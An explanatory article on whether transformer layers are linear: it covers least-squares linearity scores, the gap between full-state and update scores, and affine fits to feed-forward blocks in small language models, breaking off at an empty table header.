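# How linear are the layers of a transformer? Measuring the maps between hidden states, and what the measurements show

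## Hidden states, layers and what "linear" can mean

A transformer is a type of neural network. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call it the standard architecture for large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers changes these vectors step by step, and the model uses the result to predict the next token. Every layer contains operations that no fixed matrix can carry out. Yet Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, found that a fixed matrix predicts the vectors after a layer from the vectors before it almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 out of 1. Whether that makes a transformer linear depends on how the score works and on what "linear" means, since researchers use the word for several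 different claims.

### One token's path through the model

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. The model's most likely next token is "most". The last token of the prompt, "the", enters the model as an embedding, a vector of 3,072 numbers that is the same wherever "the" occurs. Each layer then adds something to this vector. The vector after layer $\ell$ is the token's hidden state at that layer, $h_\ell$. The running sum of the embedding and the layers' additions is called the residual stream, a term that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

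A layer has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens (here "bridge" and "Marin", among others), and the feed-forward network, or FFN, then transforms each token's vector separately. Modern models put a normalisation step before each component, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. In symbols:

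$$m_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{norm}(H_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = m_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(\mathrm{norm}(m_\ell))$$

$H_{\ell-1}$ stands for the hidden states of the token and all tokens before it, and $m_\ell$ for the vector halfway through the layer. The update, $u_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$, is the total that the layer adds.

Most of the arithmetic inside a layer is multiplication by fixed matrices. The exceptions are the normalisation, the attention weights and the activation function.

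Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. The division makes normalisation non-linear. Leaving the learned weights aside, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same vector, roughly (0.85, 1.13), whereas a linear map would give (6, 8) twice the output of (3, 4).

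An attention component consists of several heads that work in parallel. For token $i$, with $x_j$ as the normalised state of token $j$, one head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ are learned matrices and $d_h$ is the size of the head. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which yields positive weights that add up to 1. If the weights $a_{ij}$ were constants, the head's output would be a linear function of the states. But the weights depend on those same states, so a change in one vector alters both what the head adds up and in what proportions.

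The FFN computes $W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$. Without the activation function $g$, which acts on each number separately, the two matrices could be multiplied into one. A common choice for $g$ is Swish, which multiplies a number by its sigmoid (an S-shaped function between 0 and 1). Swish turns 2 into about 1.76 and −2 into about −0.24, whereas a linear function that turned 2 into 1.76 would turn −2 into −1.76. Llama's FFN also multiplies the Swish output, entry by entry, by a second linear function of the same input.

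The model normalises the hidden state once more after the last layer. The unembedding matrix then converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Researchers often judge these probabilities by perplexity. To compute it, they average the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a text, reverse the sign to get the loss, and raise $e$ to that power. A perplexity of 75 means that the predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 75 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. For Pythia-160m, a small open model with published training snapshots, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a loss of 11.043 at step 2 (a perplexity of about 62,500) and 4.323 at step 4,000 (a perplexity of 75.4).

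### Linear maps, affine maps and least squares

A map $f$ is linear if $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$ and $f(cx) = c\,f(x)$ for any number $c$. For vectors with finitely many entries, every linear map is multiplication by a matrix, and its effect on a set of basis vectors determines its effect on all vectors. Suppose a linear map of the plane sends (1, 0) to (2, 1) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. It then sends (3, 2) to 3(2, 1) + 2(0, 1) = (6, 5). An affine map applies a linear map and then adds a fixed vector. If that vector is (1, 0), the point (3, 2) goes to (7, 5) instead.

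When the true rule is not linear, a least-squares fit still finds the closest matrix, meaning the one that minimises the summed squared error over a set of examples. For example, the rule $f(x, y) = (x, |y|)$ keeps the first coordinate and drops the sign of the second. Applied to the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), it gives second coordinates of 0, 1, 0 and 1. No slope helps predict these values, because y = 1 and y = −1 both give 1. The best affine map therefore copies the first coordinate and always gives ½ for the second, with a summed squared error of 1.

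Whether an error of 1 is large depends on how it compares with the error of a simple baseline that predicts the average output for every point, which here is 3. The share of variance explained, written R², is one minus the ratio of the first error to the second, or 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67.

If the two points on the first axis move out to (10, 0) and (−10, 0), the best affine map and its error stay the same, but the crude prediction's error rises to 201, which lifts R² to 0.995. The second coordinate is exactly as non-linear as before, but it now makes up a smaller share of the crude prediction's error.

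Transformer researchers used R² in this way before the 0.99 result. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) reports linear fits to the FFNs of BERT, an early transformer from Google. The fits left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. They used all of the nearly 900,000 vectors, so none were held out. Held-out R², measured on vectors left out of the fit, is stricter because a large matrix can fit chance patterns in its data. The difference was probably small for BERT with so many vectors, but it can matter a good deal in smaller samples.

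### Four claims that share the word

Someone who calls a transformer linear may mean that the residual stream is a sum. Elhage and colleagues wrote of its "deeply linear structure" in this sense. The claim follows from the layer equations above, so it needs no measurement. It is also useful, because Ferrando and colleagues show that, apart from the last normalisation, each candidate token's score splits into separate contributions from the embedding, every attention head and every FFN. But each term in the sum can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the terms before it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* raises this objection and doubts that additivity alone guarantees anything useful for interpretability.

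Some of the largest recent models no longer have this plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes a residual stream that consists of several parallel vectors, stacked in a matrix $X_\ell$:

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\, \mathcal{F}_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

The model computes the mixing matrices $A_\ell$, $B_\ell$ and $C_\ell$ partly from $X_\ell$, so even the part of the step that only carries the old state forward varies with the input. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Kimi announced in July 2026, uses another design, Attention Residuals. In this design, the input to each component is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weights from a softmax instead of the usual fixed weight of 1 (*Delta Attention Residuals*, 2026). *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most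 interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly to other designs. Linearity scores from older models such as GPT-2 or the first Llamas may not carry over either.

A much stronger claim is that one fixed matrix predicts the next layer's hidden states over a whole corpus. To test this, researchers run a large body of text through the model, stack the hidden states before a layer as the rows of a matrix $X$ and those after it as the rows of $Y$, and find the matrix $A$ that brings $XA$ closest to $Y$. The 0.99 that Razzhigaev and colleagues report is a result of this type. Linearity in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on the text. A total can also hide a part that the matrix gets entirely wrong, as the example with the two stretched points shows.

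Other researchers look for a matrix that describes the model at or near one input. The basic tool is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. Multiplying it by a very small change in the input gives the resulting change in the output. A matrix found this way can be very different from one fitted over many points, as the rule $(x, |y|)$ shows. Around (0, 1) the rule is exactly linear, and its Jacobian leaves both coordinates unchanged. Around (0, −1) the rule is also exactly linear, but its Jacobian reverses the sign of the second coordinate. Each matrix reproduces the rule exactly in its own half of the plane, but no single matrix does so in both halves.

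In a transformer, a small change to one token's hidden state at a middle layer shifts the last-layer states of that token and the tokens after it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this shift with a Jacobian averaged over many prompts. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses an affine approximation. For a sentence such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", it approximates the map from the hidden state $s$ of "Miles Davis" to the hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet" as $Ws + b$, where $W$ is a Jacobian.

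Golden wanted a matrix that, unlike an ordinary Jacobian, is exact at the input itself. He held the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the Swish outputs at their values for one prompt, and took the derivative of what was left. The resulting matrices, called the detached Jacobian, reproduce the model's output vector for that prompt with a relative error of about one in a million, but even a slightly different input needs new matrices.

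The remaining claim, the linear representation hypothesis, is about what hidden states contain. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) defines it as the claim that a model encodes high-level concepts as directions in the space of its hidden states. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims. One is that pairs of states differ by a constant offset, $h_b - h_a \approx v$. Another is that a weighted sum of a state's coordinates, $w^\top h$, reveals whether a property is present. A third is that a state is a sum of feature directions with varying strengths.

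Any of these claims can be true or false whatever the maps between layers look like. A layer might transform its input in a highly non-linear way and still produce states in which every concept has a direction. Conversely, suppose a model encoded some property by whether two coordinates have the same sign. No direction would reveal the property, but an identity layer, which is perfectly linear, would preserve it. The algebra in Yao and colleagues implies that if the step between two layers were an exact, invertible affine map with matrix $A$, an offset $v$ before the step would become the offset $Av$ after it. Concepts that had directions would therefore keep them, though such a map would not show that any concept had a direction to begin with.

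The linearity of a transformer's layers is thus a question about matrices that stand in for the model's computation, either across a corpus or at a single input. Such matrices are useful to interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model arrives at its outputs. The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. When Golden applied it to the matrix for the bridge prompt, the strongest output directions corresponded to candidate next words such as "most" and "one". Matrices applied in sequence can also be multiplied into a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues used this to define "virtual weights" between distant layers, which measure how much a later layer picks up of what an earlier one added, though they studied toy models with at most two layers and no FFNs, and set normalisation aside. And if a matrix has an inverse,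 one can calculate which input would have produced a given output. Non-linear functions generally lack these properties. Their behaviour at one input may not carry over to another, a chain of them usually cannot be simplified, and finding the input that produced a given output may require a search.

Researchers have tested how well matrices can replace a transformer's layers in several ways. Some studies fit a matrix to a whole layer by least squares, while others, such as *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026), fit single FFNs. Other experiments swap layers for matrices and measure the effect on perplexity. Researchers have also compared scores at successive stages of training and computed derivatives, either at one input or averaged over many.

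## The linearity score and the 0.99 result

Razzhigaev and colleagues got their linearity score of 0.99 by fitting one matrix to each layer of a model. They used text from the English Wikipedia, and their published code includes a function for loading it.

### Computing the score

The calculation for one layer has four steps.

1. Stack the hidden states of $n$ tokens before the layer in $X$ and those after it in $Y$. If a hidden state has $d$ coordinates, both matrices have $n$ rows and $d$ columns.
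2. Centre both matrices by subtracting from each column its average.
3. Divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. The results, $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, both have norm 1.
4. Find the $d \times d$ matrix $A$ that brings $\tilde X A$ closest to $\tilde Y$, and subtract the remaining squared error from 1.

$$\text{linearity score} = 1 - \min_{A}\, \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y \rVert^2$$

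Centring removes any fixed vector that the layer adds to every token, so the score measures the fit of an affine map even though the formula contains only the matrix $A$. The score cannot fall below 0, because a matrix of zeros already gives an error of 1. It reaches 1 only if some affine map reproduces every output state exactly.

Of the two divisions in step 3, only the one for $Y$ affects the result. Making $X$ ten times larger just makes the best $A$ ten times smaller. Dividing $Y$ by its norm turns the squared error into a fraction of the total variation among the output states. With matrices that are centred but keep their original size, the same score is

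$$1 - \frac{\min_A \lVert XA - Y \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

This is R², with the squared errors added up over all tokens and all coordinates. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) had already listed it as "linear regression" among the ways to compare the internal states of neural networks, and said they knew of nobody who had used it for that purpose.

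Kornblith and colleagues also showed that this score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the input states. For the output states, it stays the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale. Stretching a single output coordinate changes the score because coordinates that vary more contribute more to the total, so a few very large coordinates can determine the result.

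A layer can get a high score and still destroy a lot of information, because the score only measures how well a linear map predicts the layer's output from its input. A layer that set half of the coordinates to zero and left the rest alone would get a perfect 1, since a matrix can do exactly that. Predicting the input from the output would be much less accurate, because half of the coordinates would have been erased.

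Razzhigaev and colleagues derived their score from an older measure, Procrustes similarity. A Procrustes fit rotates or reflects one cloud of points to bring it as close as possible to another. It uses only orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths and angles. The version in the Python library nidl also allows a shift and a uniform change of scale. The standard way to find the best rotation, given in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), is to take the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = P\,\Sigma\,Q^\top$, discard the singular values in $\Sigma$, and use $R = PQ^\top$.

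The linearity score keeps the Procrustes formula but lets $A$ be any matrix, which may also stretch the cloud in one direction, shear it or flatten it. The score is therefore at least as high as the score for the best rotation. Suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate of the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A general matrix can reproduce this exactly and scores 1, while the best rotation leaves the points where they are and scores about 0.90.

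Razzhigaev and colleagues fitted matrices that could stretch the hidden states as well as rotate them, so their score of 0.99 is not evidence that layers do little more than rotate. The abstract of the published paper calls it a "Procrustes similarity score", which could suggest otherwise to a reader who knows the older measure. Hidden states also change in size, which rotation cannot cause. In five 12-layer models that Oskin trained, they grew by a factor of 1.74 between layers 8 and 11.

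### The results for pretrained models

The paper appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024. It covers the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, among others. All of these are decoders, in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. Razzhigaev and colleagues plotted each layer's score against its depth and found values close to 1 for every decoder they tested.

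They also computed an update linearity score, which uses the update $U = Y - X$ as the target in place of $Y$. These scores were markedly lower. They named this score "centered" in their software, which is confusing because both scores use centred data, and the word here refers to subtracting the input state.

Razzhigaev and colleagues connected the drop with a third measurement, the size of the updates. They found that the vector a layer adds is small compared with the residual stream, so the states before and after the layer point in almost the same direction. They offered this as a partial explanation of the high scores, and wrote that the linearity "is not as straightforward as it is initially estimated". The paper has included this qualification from the beginning, even in its abstract, though the title omits it.

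A score for a whole layer is also an average over tokens, so it can easily hide large errors on a few of them. If all output states are about equally far from their mean, a score of 0.99 could come from a matrix that is exact for 99 tokens out of 100 and no better than guessing the mean state for the hundredth. The authors plotted the distribution of the linear fit's errors for OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters. In some layers the distribution has a long tail, with small errors for most tokens and very large ones for a few. The authors suggest that rare features on a few tokens trigger strongly non-linear processing, and that this processing matters a good deal for what the model does. The long tails fit that idea, but the plots don't show whether the tokens with large errors are important to the model's predictions.

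A series of exactly linear layers is itself linear, because the product of any number of matrices is a matrix. (Affine maps also combine into a single affine map.) This makes another of the paper's suggestions harder to accept. Razzhigaev and colleagues write that a series of seemingly linear layers may produce a non-linear result, and that the cumulative effect of linear transformations might encode intricate non-linear representations. Any non-linearity in the whole model must come from the errors left by the linear fits, which for a layer with a score of 0.99 make up the remaining 0.01.

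The authors also call the property "exclusive to transformer decoders". Supporting this claim would require low scores from other kinds of transformer, such as encoders, in which tokens receive information from both directions, but the paper contains none. In the limitations section, the authors reasonably caution that they looked predominantly at decoders and that the findings may not carry over to encoder-only or encoder-decoder models. The claim is also open to doubt because the arithmetic behind the high scores does not depend on the direction in which information flows.

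### Why small updates produce high scores

The two scores differ only in their target, $Y$ or $U$, and a short calculation connects them exactly. Let $X$ and $Y$ be centred, so that $U = Y - X$ is centred too. For any matrix $A$, the error in predicting the output is

$$Y - XA = (X + U) - XA = U - X(A - I)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The right-hand side is the error in predicting the update with the matrix $B = A - I$. Every choice of $A$ gives a $B$, and every $B$ comes from some $A$, so the smallest possible error is the same in both problems. Call its square $E$.

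Predicting the next state is exactly as hard as predicting the update, because the matrix can copy the input state. Oskin uses the same algebra in reverse. If $Ah$ is the best linear description of what a layer adds to a state $h$, then $(I + A)h$ describes the next state.

The scores differ because they divide $E$ by different amounts. The linearity score is $1 - E/\lVert Y\rVert^2$ and the update linearity score is $1 - E/\lVert U\rVert^2$. Eliminating $E$ gives

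$$1 - \text{linearity score} = (1 - \text{update linearity score}) \times \frac{\lVert U\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

Suppose the update's norm is a tenth of the output's, so the last factor is 0.01. If a matrix explains none of the update's variance, the update score is 0, but the linearity score is still 0.99. If a matrix explains 40% of the variance, the linearity score rises to 0.994. The table gives the linearity score for some other combinations.

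| Norm of the update ÷ norm of the output | Update score 0 | Update score 0.4 | Update score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.960 | 0.976 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.850 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.900 |

In the top row, the range from complete failure to near-perfect prediction of the update covers less than one hundredth of the scale. In the bottom row, the two scores are equal.

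The earlier rule $(x, y) \to (x, |y|)$ can serve as a small layer. Of its four points, only (0, −1) moves, so the update is (0, 2) for that point and zero for the others. After centring, the squared norms of the output and the update are both 3, and the linearity score and update score are both 0.67. Moving the two points on the first axis out to (10, 0) and (−10, 0) raises the linearity score to 0.995, as before, but the update score stays at 0.67 because the updates don't change.

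A deep enough stack of layers would also get high linearity scores if each layer added only noise. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) contains a simple model of the residual stream in which each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up, so the expected squared length of the state after $L$ layers is $L$. The latest update makes up only $1/L$ of that total. No matrix can predict this update from the previous state, because it is independent of everything before it, so its update score is 0 (given enough tokens to rule out chance patterns). The linearity score would still be 0.9 at the tenth layer and 0.99 at the hundredth, and it would approach 1 with depth.

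Real models reach such scores with far fewer layers than the random stack (the smallest GPT-2 has only 12), so their updates must be proportionally smaller, partly predictable, or both.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* why later updates tend to be small relative to the state. Each component receives a normalised state, so at the start of training all components produce outputs of the same expected size, while the residual stream they write to grows from layer to layer. Training could make up for this by giving the later layers larger weights, but most developers use weight decay, which penalises large weights. They also measured the updates in Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from Meta, on ten mathematics word problems. Relative to the state, the updates were fairly steady in size through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply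 around the middle and grew again in the last few.

The identity implies that a layer after the drop gets a higher linearity score than one before it, even if a matrix predicts both layers' updates equally well. However, the figures from Csordás and colleagues can't be used directly in the identity. They divide the size of the update by that of the input state and average the result over tokens without centring, whereas the identity uses the norms of the whole centred matrices. If a layer adds the same vector to every token, the update looks larger in their figures, but centring removes that vector from the norms in the identity.

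In *MLLM-Microscope*, Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026) applied both scores to LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, two models that accept images as well as text. They report almost perfect linearity for image and text tokens, with and without the residual. In their printed formula for the update score, they divide the two sets of states by their norms, subtract one from the other, and fit a matrix to the difference without dividing it by its own norm. Only that missing division distinguishes the two scores. Without it, replacing $A$ by $A - I$ turns one formula into the other, so the two scores are equal whatever the layers do.

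The error may be only in the printed formula. Mussabayev and Mussabayev built their software on the 2024 code, and its documentation describes the second score as the ordinary linearity score between $X$ and $Y - X$, which includes the division. But their text-token scores have another problem, because they come from 1,563 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, and with so few tokens a matrix can generally fit any output perfectly.

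### Which score describes the layer

The residual connection carries the old state forward whatever the layer computes, so we can learn little about the layer's attention and FFN from a score that gives credit for this copy. We need the update score to measure how closely a matrix can imitate what these components add to the state.

The linearity score can conceal large differences in how linear the layers' updates are. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) fitted a matrix to the updates of each of the 32 layers of Mistral 7B, using 8,192 tokens of Wikipedia text. The matrix explained 17% of the squared size of the update in the first layer, 45% in the sixth, 58% in the sixteenth and 93% in the last. If every update had a fifth of the output's norm, the linearity scores of the first, sixteenth and last layers would be 0.967, 0.983 and 0.997, so all three would look nearly linear.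 The low percentages are more likely to be too high than too low, because Salfati scored each matrix on the tokens used to fit it, and a matrix with 4,096 columns can fit many chance patterns in 8,192 tokens.

For GPT-2, Salfati reports an update score of about 0.95 at every depth, which is about the highest score the method can give. The fitted map can only produce outputs in the strongest directions of the update, chosen so that together they hold 95% of its variance. A score of 0.95 therefore means that the fit was almost perfect within those directions, and there may be very few of them. When *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* tested GPT-2's FFNs separately, the scores ran from 0.22 to 0.996. An update score is better than a linearity score for judging a layer, but it also adds up variance, so a few large coordinates can dominate it too.

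Another of Salfati's experiments shows that variance can be a poor guide to importance. Salfati projected GPT-2's hidden states in the middle layers onto the 64 directions, out of 768, with the most variance. These directions held about 99% of the variance, yet the model's perplexity rose from 47 to 524. With 256 directions and about 99.9% of the variance, it was still 145. Projecting hidden states differs from replacing a layer with its best matrix, so these figures do not measure how much perplexity would rise at a linearity score of 0.99. But they show that an error of 1% in variance is not necessarily harmless.

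The first score is still worth reporting, because the next layer takes the whole state as input, so its output depends on how far that whole state is off. If a layer adds almost nothing, a matrix that gets the addition entirely wrong will do little damage, and a poor update score would make the layer seem harder to replace than it is. The error relative to the full state is therefore a natural first guide for anyone who wants to remove layers or replace them with matrices.

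*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) provides some evidence that this relative error tracks the effect on the model's output. For each of many tokens, Yoo fitted a simple map to the layer's action on the most similar hidden states, replaced the true next state with the map's prediction, and ran the rest of the model. The model's output probabilities tended to change more when the relative error was larger. The average rank correlation between the error and the change, which would be 1 if both ranked the tokens in the same order, was between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2.

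Yoo found that the correlation between a linear map's error and the damage varied with the size of the error. It was 0.80 where errors averaged 18% of the state's length, but only 0.06 where they averaged 62%. An 18% error in length is about 3% in squared length, or a linearity score of roughly 0.97, so the correlation was strongest in the range where most published scores lie. However, Yoo used a different map for each neighbourhood of states, and a single matrix for a whole corpus has larger errors that may behave differently. Yoo also did not test whether the error relative to the update would have predicted the damage just as well.

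The two scores answer different needs, and publishing both costs almost nothing, since one fit yields both. Anyone who has the linearity score and the ratio of the norms can also work out the update score. An even simpler remedy is to print the score that the identity matrix gets by copying the input, which is $1 - \lVert U\rVert^2/\lVert Y\rVert^2$. The update score is then the share of the remaining gap that the fitted matrix closes:

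$$\text{update linearity score} = \frac{\text{linearity score} - \text{copying score}}{1 - \text{copying score}}$$

With a linearity score of 0.994 and a copying score of 0.99, this gives 0.4.

Oskin reports results this way for a rotation that predicts how a set of concept directions moves from one layer to the next. The rotation is fitted to ordinary token states and predicts the new positions with an R² of 0.93. Leaving the directions where they were already gives 0.76, so the rotation accounts for about 70% of the variance that copying leaves unexplained.

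## Fits to single feed-forward networks, and what distorts a score

An FFN is easier to test than a whole layer. It handles each token's vector separately, and its output does not include the old state, so a matrix cannot get a high score just by copying it. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Stuart Whipp fitted an affine map to every FFN in GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, three small models that each have 12 layers and hidden states with 768 coordinates.

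### The scores of 36 FFNs

For each FFN, Whipp recorded the input and output vectors for about 15,000 tokens of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The input vectors had already been normalised, so the test covers only the FFN itself. Whipp solved the least-squares problem exactly on four fifths of the tokens and measured the map's R² on the remaining fifth. In the table, FFN 0 belongs to the first layer.

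| FFN | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Neighbouring FFNs can have very different scores. In llama-160m, FFN 3 is almost perfectly linear by this measure, while FFN 4 scores 0.39. The models also share no common trend with depth. Pythia's scores mostly rise after FFN 4, but GPT-2's fall to 0.22 at FFN 8 before they rise again.

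GPT-2 and Pythia-160m both use the GELU activation function, yet FFN 1 scores 0.95 in one and 0.45 in the other. At FFN 8 the order reverses, and the scores are 0.22 and 0.82. Whipp concludes that linearity is learned rather than determined by architecture. The comparison rules out width, depth and activation function as sufficient explanations, but the architectures differ in other ways. For example, Pythia feeds the same state to attention and the FFN in parallel, whereas GPT-2 runs them one after the other. Comparing two training runs of a single architecture from different random starts would test the claim better.

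The profiles depend little on the text. Whipp repeated the fits on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and each model's new profile correlated at 0.95 or more with the old one. The average change in R² was between 0.03 and 0.07, and the largest was about 0.20. All three texts are in English, so other languages or computer code might give different results.

Individual scores are less certain than the overall shape. FFN 10 of GPT-2 scored 0.67 in the survey and 0.74 in a run with about 30,000 tokens, but it averaged only 0.43 when Whipp split the tokens into five consecutive stretches and held out each in turn. The standard deviation across the five stretches was 0.06, so something other than the choice of stretch probably caused the lower average.

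Whipp tested two FFNs of a larger model, TinyLlama-1.1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 coordinates, and found far lower R² scores of 0.04 to 0.07. Whipp treats these fits as indicating direction only, and the number of tokens is another reason for caution, as explained below.

### What the matrices leave out

Llama's FFNs multiply two functions of the input together, so products are an obvious candidate for explaining the variance that an affine map leaves unexplained. Whipp froze each affine map and trained a small extra branch on the remaining error. This branch could multiply combinations of input coordinates with each other, but only through 16 dimensions.

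It recovered very little. The median gain in R² was below 0.01, and the largest was 0.126, at FFN 2 of Pythia-160m. Across the 36 FFNs, the gains had a correlation of only 0.004 with the share of variance left to recover. For example, FFN 4 of llama-160m had 61% of its variance left to recover and gained 0.004, while FFN 1 had 53% left and gained 0.078.

Whipp infers that the rest is of higher order or spread over many parts of the FFN. The second explanation is more likely, at least for llama-160m, because its FFN has 3,072 hidden units that each compute a product, and a branch of rank 16 can imitate only a small fraction of them. Another control, which replaced the affine map with a small two-layer network, did somewhat better, raising R² at FFN 1 of llama-160m from 0.40 to 0.48 (this run used more tokens than the survey). Adding explicit products to that network changed R² by at most 0.002.

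### Good fits that damage the model

Whipp also replaced each FFN in the running model with its affine map and measured perplexity on WikiText-2. A higher R² did not reliably mean a smaller increase in perplexity. In llama-160m, where perplexity started at about 41, replacing FFN 0 (R² of 0.96) raised it by 76 points, and replacing FFN 3 (R² of 0.98) raised it by 40. Replacing FFN 0 of GPT-2 raised perplexity by only 2.6 points, although the map had a lower R² of 0.79. The TinyLlama maps explained almost none of the variance, yet they raised perplexity by only 2.9 to 5.1 points, from 19.8.

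The pattern was similar on *Moby-Dick*, where the two llama maps caused losses of 72 and 57 points. Whipp's explanation is that small errors in the early layers strongly affect the rest of the model. The size of the FFN's contribution probably matters too. R² compares the error with the FFN's own output, so a 4% error does more harm where the FFN supplies most of the hidden state than where it makes a small correction.

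A difference of a few thousandths in R² can have a large effect on a model's predictions. At FFN 0 of llama-160m, adding the product branch raised R² by only 0.002 but reduced the perplexity increase from 76 points to 43. At FFN 3 it reduced the increase from 40 points to 12, again with little gain in R². In the later FFNs, the branch made almost no difference to perplexity.

Other replacements raised perplexity only slightly. An affine map has an eighth of the parameters of a GPT-2 FFN, and replacing FFN 1 with one raised perplexity by 0.77 points in the run with more tokens. After the map alone was trained for 200 more steps on Wikipedia text, perplexity was 6.9 points lower than in the original model. This comparison favors the map, because GPT-2 had not trained on Wikipedia before. When Whipp gave the original FFN the same extra training, perplexity fell by 20.7 points.

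### Too few tokens

A fit can reach a perfect score even when the data contain no linear relation. A linear fit uses $d$ slopes to predict one output coordinate from $d$ input coordinates. With $n$ centred tokens, the slopes must satisfy at most $n-1$ independent equations. If $d$ is at least $n-1$, some choice of slopes generally satisfies them all, even when the outputs are random numbers.

*MLLM-Microscope* computed its text scores from 1,563 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, which is few enough tokens for a linear map to fit them exactly. Mussabayev and Mussabayev found a smooth curve for LLaVA-NeXT and a jagged one for OmniFusion, but an exact fit would give a flat line at 1 for both. The jaggedness is therefore weak evidence about the layers, and one possible cause is numerical error in solving for the matrix.

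With more tokens than coordinates the inflation shrinks but does not vanish. For outputs unrelated to the inputs, the expected R² on the tokens used for the fit is

$$\frac{d}{n-1}$$

The same paper used 21,964 image tokens, which is enough to prevent an automatic perfect score, but a fitted matrix would still explain about 19% of the variance of pure noise. With two tokens per coordinate, as in Salfati's fits to Mistral 7B, a matrix fitted without a penalty explains half the variance of noise. Salfati used ridge regression, which limits this effect by penalising large entries in the matrix. The result then also depends on the strength of the penalty, which can make the score too low.

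Testing on held-out tokens removes the inflation, but a small sample now biases the score downwards, because the chance patterns in the matrix add error on new text. For normally distributed inputs and pure noise as the output, the expected held-out R² is roughly

$$-\frac{d}{n-d-1}$$

with $n$ as the number of tokens used for the fit. With 12,000 tokens (four fifths of 15,000), this comes to −0.07 for the three small models and −0.21 for TinyLlama, whose states are wider. The median R² of single output coordinates in TinyLlama's deeper FFN was in fact −0.21.

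Whipp used between 15,000 and 30,000 tokens per FFN. For that range, the same approximation implies that the best possible matrix for TinyLlama would have an R² of about 0.12 to 0.23 with unlimited text, rather than 0.04 to 0.07. These FFNs would still be far from linear, but their scores would differ less from those of the smaller models. Repeating the fits with ten times as many tokens would show whether this estimate is right.

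### A few coordinates with most of the variance

R² sums squared errors over all coordinates, so a coordinate with a hundred times the variance of another has a hundred times the weight. Whipp therefore computed two more numbers for each FFN. The first is the median per-feature R², the median of the R² values for individual output coordinates, which measures the typical quality of the fit regardless of the coordinates' sizes. The second is the effective rank, the smallest $k$ at which the best rank-$k$ matrix reaches 90% of the full R². A matrix of rank $k$ can only produce outputs in $k$ independent directions.

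| FFN | R² | Median per-feature R² | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
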